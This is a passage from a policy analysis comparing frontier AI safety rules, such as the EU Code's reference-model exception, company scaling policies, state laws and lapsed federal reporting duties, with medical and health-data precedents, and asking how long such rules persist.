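The EU Code requires outside evaluators unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *reference model*. The second exception resembles the substantial equivalence test for medical devices, because both compare a new product with one already on the market.

The developer compares the new model with the reference model separately for each risk, such as help with biological weapons. The new model must score no higher on relevant up-to-date tests, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must not know of any difference in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well, so it will usually be one of the developer's own models.

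The reference model should normally have been through the Code's full assessment, though the Code also appears to accept models that were already on sale when it was published. These older models resemble the devices sold before 1976. But a model that skipped outside evaluation has not completed the full assessment, so it should not be able to serve as the next reference. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the skipped work. These rules should make it much harder to build a long chain of small changes like the one behind the ASR XL hip.

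The exception is also narrower, since it excuses a developer from outside evaluation but not from its own assessment of the model. Smaller and cheaper versions are more likely to qualify than new flagship models, which usually score higher than their predecessors. The main weakness is that the tests can miss large differences in capability. If the reference model already answers 99 percent of the questions correctly, a much more capable model might gain only one point.

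Company policies use a looser comparison. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause drew criticism at the time.

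Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows a *marginal risk* argument, in which the company justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models already pose similar dangers. If ten developers each contribute a tenth of the total risk, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would remove only 10 percent of it, but if all ten go ahead for that reason, the whole risk remains. Anthropic limits the argument by promising to say when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, both its board and its oversight trust must approve.

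Relying on marginal risk is closer than the EU exception to the 510(k) route, which the Supreme Court said concerned equivalence rather than safety. A careless rival can lower the standard for everyone else, much as an unsafe predicate can for later devices. The important difference is that Congress made equivalence a sufficient reason to let a device onto the market, while no AI law yet gives a developer that right. A company that relies on marginal risk can change its policy at any time, and a regulator can refuse to accept the argument.

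### Duties that disappeared

The federal reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order lasted the shortest time. It required developers to report their training plans, their protections against model theft and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order. The duty depended on an executive order that a later president could revoke, and few companies had built processes around it. Part of it survives in the confidential summaries that large developers must send to the states.

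SB 1047 never took effect, but some of its requirements reappeared in later state laws. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, and operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. CSIS found no shutdown duty in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Requirements for published safety plans and incident reports reappeared in all three state laws. Whistleblower protections returned in California, but New York's legislators removed them from their bill.

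The table shows where each duty stood in early December 2026.

| Duty | First form | Legal form | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Compulsory for large developers in three states; detailed in the EU Code | Nine versions at Anthropic; OpenAI began rewriting its second version in August 2026 |
| Stop if safeguards fall short | The same policy, then the Seoul commitments of 2024 | None in the states; EU signatories go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable | Anthropic made its pledge conditional in February 2026 |
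| Publish a model report | Model cards, 2019 | A public report at release in the states; a fuller report to the EU's AI Office | Risk tests added; results for different groups of people not required by the states |
| Report incidents | Mostly drafted by lawmakers, from 2024 | 15 days in California and Illinois; 72 hours in New York; 2 to 15 days under the EU Code | The 72-hour period in SB 1047 reappeared in New York |
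| Accept outside testing | Voluntary tests by researchers and government institutes, 2022 to 2024 | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028; outside evaluators under the EU Code, with exceptions | Dropped from the California and New York bills; still voluntary at federal level |
| Report training runs to the federal government | Executive order, October 2023 | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Be able to shut a model down | SB 1047, 2024 | None | Vetoed, and absent from the later state laws |

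## How far do the health cases carry over to frontier AI?

Most duties on AI developers are less than three years old, so it is too early to know whether they will last as long as HL7 version 2 or the 510(k) route for medical devices. The health cases are a guide only where the forces that kept a health standard in place also exist in AI. There are four main reasons to doubt that the cases carry over: AI involves far fewer parties, it changes faster, it can rewrite software, and governments treat it as a matter of national security.

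### A few companies instead of thousands of hospitals

Replacing the American billing format requires thousands of insurers, hospitals and software vendors to switch together, while frontier AI has only a handful of developers. CSIS found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had given regulators their views on every framework it compared.

Small groups can change course quickly, as the medical editors did over trial registration. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes a similar case in genetics. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and a committee asked researchers worldwide to pause some experiments until they understood the dangers. Laboratories complied, and about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on how to resume. The later consensus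 against editing human embryos was weaker. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited embryos against his country's rules and that babies had been born from them. By then more people had a stake in the research, and it involved more money.

Frontier AI resembles genetics in 1975 in its small number of leading developers, and genetics in 2018 in its commercial stakes. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI research, but Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it. Developers also cannot change a statute by agreeing among themselves.

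The kind of standard matters more than the number of companies. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, distinguish standards that let technologies work together from standards that limit harm to other people. Companies need the first kind, such as a common railway gauge, so they adopt it without much pressure. They usually adopt the second kind under pressure from regulators or customers, or out of concern for their reputation.

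HL7 version 2 exists so that different systems can exchange data, while almost all frontier AI rules exist to limit harm. One developer's safety framework does not have to work with another's, so the network effect that kept hospitals on version 2 is mostly missing. HIPAA's privacy rules, trial registration and the 510(k) route are closer comparisons because they also exist to limit harm.

### Rules that go out of date

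Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and found that formal standards bodies struggle to keep up with AI development. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard. If work on a standard had begun when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and taken the full 36 months, the standard would have appeared in March 2026, a month before Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. Interviewees also said that a certificate for a language model might soon lose its value because developers keep changing the model.

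The study looked closely at only one issue, fairness in language models, and its authors do not present it as representative. They recommend that formal bodies keep to settled management practices and leave detailed test methods to faster groups, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes.

But an obsolete rule can stay in force. The EU's INSPIRE Directive of 2007 set common formats for environmental data, which at the time meant fixed datasets. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that the directive fitted badly with the live sensors that came later, and that the Netherlands had to build costly software to connect its air quality systems. HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers is also still in force, though it was written for older kinds of data.

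AI companies can also adapt to a rule much faster than hospitals can. According to Crowell & Moring, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, designed to fit the laws of all three states, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Rapid change is therefore more likely to make a rule less useful than to end it.

### When AI writes the software

Many banks and government agencies still run programs written decades ago in the language COBOL. According to Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI*, the most expensive step in replacing these programs has been working out what the old code does, and Anthropic's coding tool can automate much of that work. CIO Dive reports that one bank claims its own AI tool cut week-long coding tasks to half a day.

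Thomas (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, replied for IBM that translating code is different from modernising a platform. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization* reports IBM's argument that moving the code cannot reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software. Anthropic sells the tool and IBM sells the mainframes, so neither is neutral. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) offers more independent evidence from an AI agent's migration of a working industrial system. It describes where the method works well and where it runs into trouble, but one migration cannot show the typical saving.

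The saving from AI depends on how much of the switching cost is software work. Suppose that understanding and rewriting software makes up 40 percent of the cost of moving a hospital off HL7 version 2, and the rest goes on testing, retraining and agreeing with other organisations what each local code means. If AI cut the cost of the software work by 90 percent, as at the bank, the total would fall by 36 percent. AI may also do much of the testing, but hospitals would still have to agree on what their codes mean.

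Cheaper software could also help an old format survive. If an AI agent can translate cheaply between version 2 and FHIR, a hospital has less reason to replace version 2, just as insurers have less reason to upgrade when clearinghouses convert claims for them.

Software costs do little to keep legal definitions in place. Congress could redefine "covered entity" without anyone rewriting a program, and state legislatures could change the compute thresholds in their AI laws just as easily. By making software cheaper to rewrite, AI therefore weakens lock-in most for technical formats, which are already the least useful guide to frontier AI rules.

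Frontier AI may also create a new kind of lock-in. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes "software production lock-in", in which an organisation can easily replace its programs but depends on the AI model that writes them. If thousands of companies depended on one developer's model, they would have a reason to oppose any rule that might take it off the market.

### Decisions made on security grounds

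In June 2026 an export control order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. No health regulator in the earlier cases acted nearly as fast. Another order that month, on voluntary testing, set no compute threshold. According to Crowell & Moring, it lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, so one official can change the definition.

Neither order repealed a state law, though. Security rules can also become hard to remove, and Vermeer's history of encryption gives the best example. From about 1980 the United States treated encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of the stronger ones. Commercial use then grew, American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals, and a 1996 report from the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The government dropped most of the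 controls within a few years.

By then standards writers had allowed for weak "export-grade" encryption so that products could be sold abroad. The law changed fairly quickly, but some systems kept the weak option after the controls had gone, and researchers linked it to flaws they found in 2023 in a radio standard used by police and emergency services.

### Copied laws, paid staff and stored documents

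The first reason to expect AI rules to last is that states copy one another's laws. Each copy is a separate statute, so repealing one leaves the others in place. If the three state laws each had a 5 percent chance of repeal every year, any one would have a 40 percent chance of repeal within ten years, but the chance of losing all three would be about 6 percent. That assumes the three legislatures decide independently, and Congress could override all three laws with one Act.

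States may also copy AI laws only from states controlled by the same party. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 policies adopted since the 1950s. Until 2000, a state was most likely to copy its neighbours. Since then, the best predictor of copying has been whether the same party controls both states, and policies have spread faster. The study cannot prove what causes these patterns, and its main data source does not record repeals, because they are rare. Democrats controlled all three states that passed frontier AI laws, but Illinois's House passed its bill unanimously and its Senate nearly so, which is unusual for a partisan measure.

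Regulators and auditors will also gain a stake in the rules. New York will charge large developers a fee to help fund the office that supervises them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). These developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years. Illinois's audit requirement will create paid work for outside firms from 2028.

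These groups may matter less than public attention, which was the best explanation for policy persistence in Freitas-Groff's study of close state referendums. His summary, *How long do policy changes matter?*, adds that policies were less persistent if they directly affected more people or had received more news coverage. AI is constantly in the news, so its rules are not yet protected by public inattention the way HIPAA's list of identifiers is.

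Documents will accumulate too, but slowly. California requires large developers to send a summary of their internal risk assessments every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. If ten companies do so, the state will receive 40 a year, whereas the FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year under 510(k). Unlike a device clearance, a new summary does not depend legally on an earlier one. Illinois goes further by requiring the risk summaries in public reports to be machine-readable, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If researchers and auditors write software to read these files, changing the format will become harder, though AI can probably convert the files easily.

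### Early companies and the rules they help to write

Regulators who wait to learn about a technology face the Collingridge dilemma, in which the technology becomes harder to change as they learn more about it. Callander (2025) gives a political reason for this in *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Regulators learn about AI's harms mostly by watching people use it, so learning requires the industry to grow. As it grows, it gains employees, money, a sympathetic public message and a presence in more electoral districts. By the time regulators know which rule they want, the industry may be strong enough to block it.

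Callander then argues that this can lock in technology as well as law. The first companies in the market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own products. Suppose the leading developers release a new model every few months, and the law requires a safety report for each release. A newcomer whose model changed every day would struggle to comply. It might copy the leaders' approach even if its own was better, and nobody would find out what its own approach could have done.

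The chapter makes a short theoretical argument and does not test these claims with data. The state laws passed so far are consistent with it, since they stay close to company practice, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, including its audits. But legislators may have copied company practice simply because nobody had tried anything else. Many of the same academics and campaign groups also worked on several of the laws, which could explain the similarities. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's vetoed bill and then led a working group on the EU's code.

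Influence also differs between institutions. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that some large technology companies had great influence at ISO, partly because they placed experts on several national committees and each country has one vote. One interviewee contrasted company staff who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who can barely manage five. OpenAI was largely absent, so the companies with the most influence over formal AI standards may not be the ones building the most advanced models.

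### What others have drawn from history

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The study concluded that none is a perfect match and the right model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs scarce hardware that governments can track, nuclear controls are the most useful precedent. If anyone can build it on ordinary computers, genetic engineering may be a better one. Vermeer chose these four partly because influential people were already proposing them as models, so the comparison, though careful, cannot show how well technology rules usually work.

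Faveri and colleagues also used four cases, including the 1865 telegraph convention and the internet, and concluded that agreeing on standards early costs much less than connecting incompatible systems later. They give no cost figures, and American health records are a partial counterexample, because regulating data exchange late led to a better format.

In *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI*, Vreeman (2025), HL7's chief standards officer, credits FHIR's success to an open community. Vreeman expects common standards for documenting AI models and thinks the only question is whether they arrive before or after a catastrophe. This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, published by an organisation that would write such standards. Vreeman also concedes that nearly everyone in health care agreed on the need to record where data came from, but organisations built their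 own methods because few had a business reason to share one. That supports Roberts and Ziosi's point about standards that nobody needs in order to connect their systems.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, by Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, describes a workshop that combined historical cases with planning for the future. The paper calls the workshop an initial exploration and recommends that future workshops test whether the history helps.

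### What a few cases can establish

The ASR XL hip implant proves that a long chain of comparisons can lead to a product very different from anything regulators ever tested, so anyone writing a similar comparison into AI rules has good reason to guard against the same fault. But one case does not show that such chains usually end badly, and most devices cleared under 510(k) have never been recalled.

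The cases are much weaker evidence of how often early choices survive. Eight of the twelve health choices compared earlier survived, but the twelve were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 90 percent.

Freitas-Groff's study of hundreds of referendums gives a better estimate than the health cases of how often policies persist, but it covers a different kind of rule. It had too few votes on any one subject to show whether technology laws behave differently. It also found signs that policies persist less when legislators can adjust them up or down, as they could with a compute threshold or a reporting deadline.

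*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. It relays similar warnings that history happens only once, the record may be biased, and nobody can observe what would have happened under another policy. Hatz still defends such comparisons, because differences can be as instructive as similarities. If a policy worked for uranium because inspectors could find it, regulators would need a way to find software before trying the same policy there. Similarly, HL7 version 2 lasted because hospitals had to exchange messages, which is a reason not to expect safety frameworks to last in the same way.

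### When persistence is the purpose

Some rules work only because people cannot easily abandon them. Trial registration protects readers because researchers cannot quietly choose a new primary outcome after seeing their results. Similarly, a company's promise to stop training an unsafe model is worth little if the company can withdraw it when stopping becomes expensive.

New York's first frontier AI law shows that a rule can be weakened or removed before anyone depends on it. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul had made her signature conditional on amendments, and by the end of March 2026 these had removed the ban before it took effect and cut the maximum fines to $1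 million and $3 million.

Callander therefore wants legislators to give AI rules some protection from the industry's growing influence, for example by creating a dedicated agency early. In the United States, the Senate's supermajority rule would then make the agency hard to abolish. The same rule has helped preserve the ban on a patient identifier.

One way to limit that drawback is to make the duty hard to repeal but the details easy to revise. Faveri and colleagues give the example of the EU's NanoDefine project, which built a tool for deciding whether a material counts as a nanomaterial. The designers expected the legal definition to change, so when the European Commission revised it, the project could update the tool without starting again. Someone still has to make the revisions, as HIPAA's unrevised list of identifiers shows.
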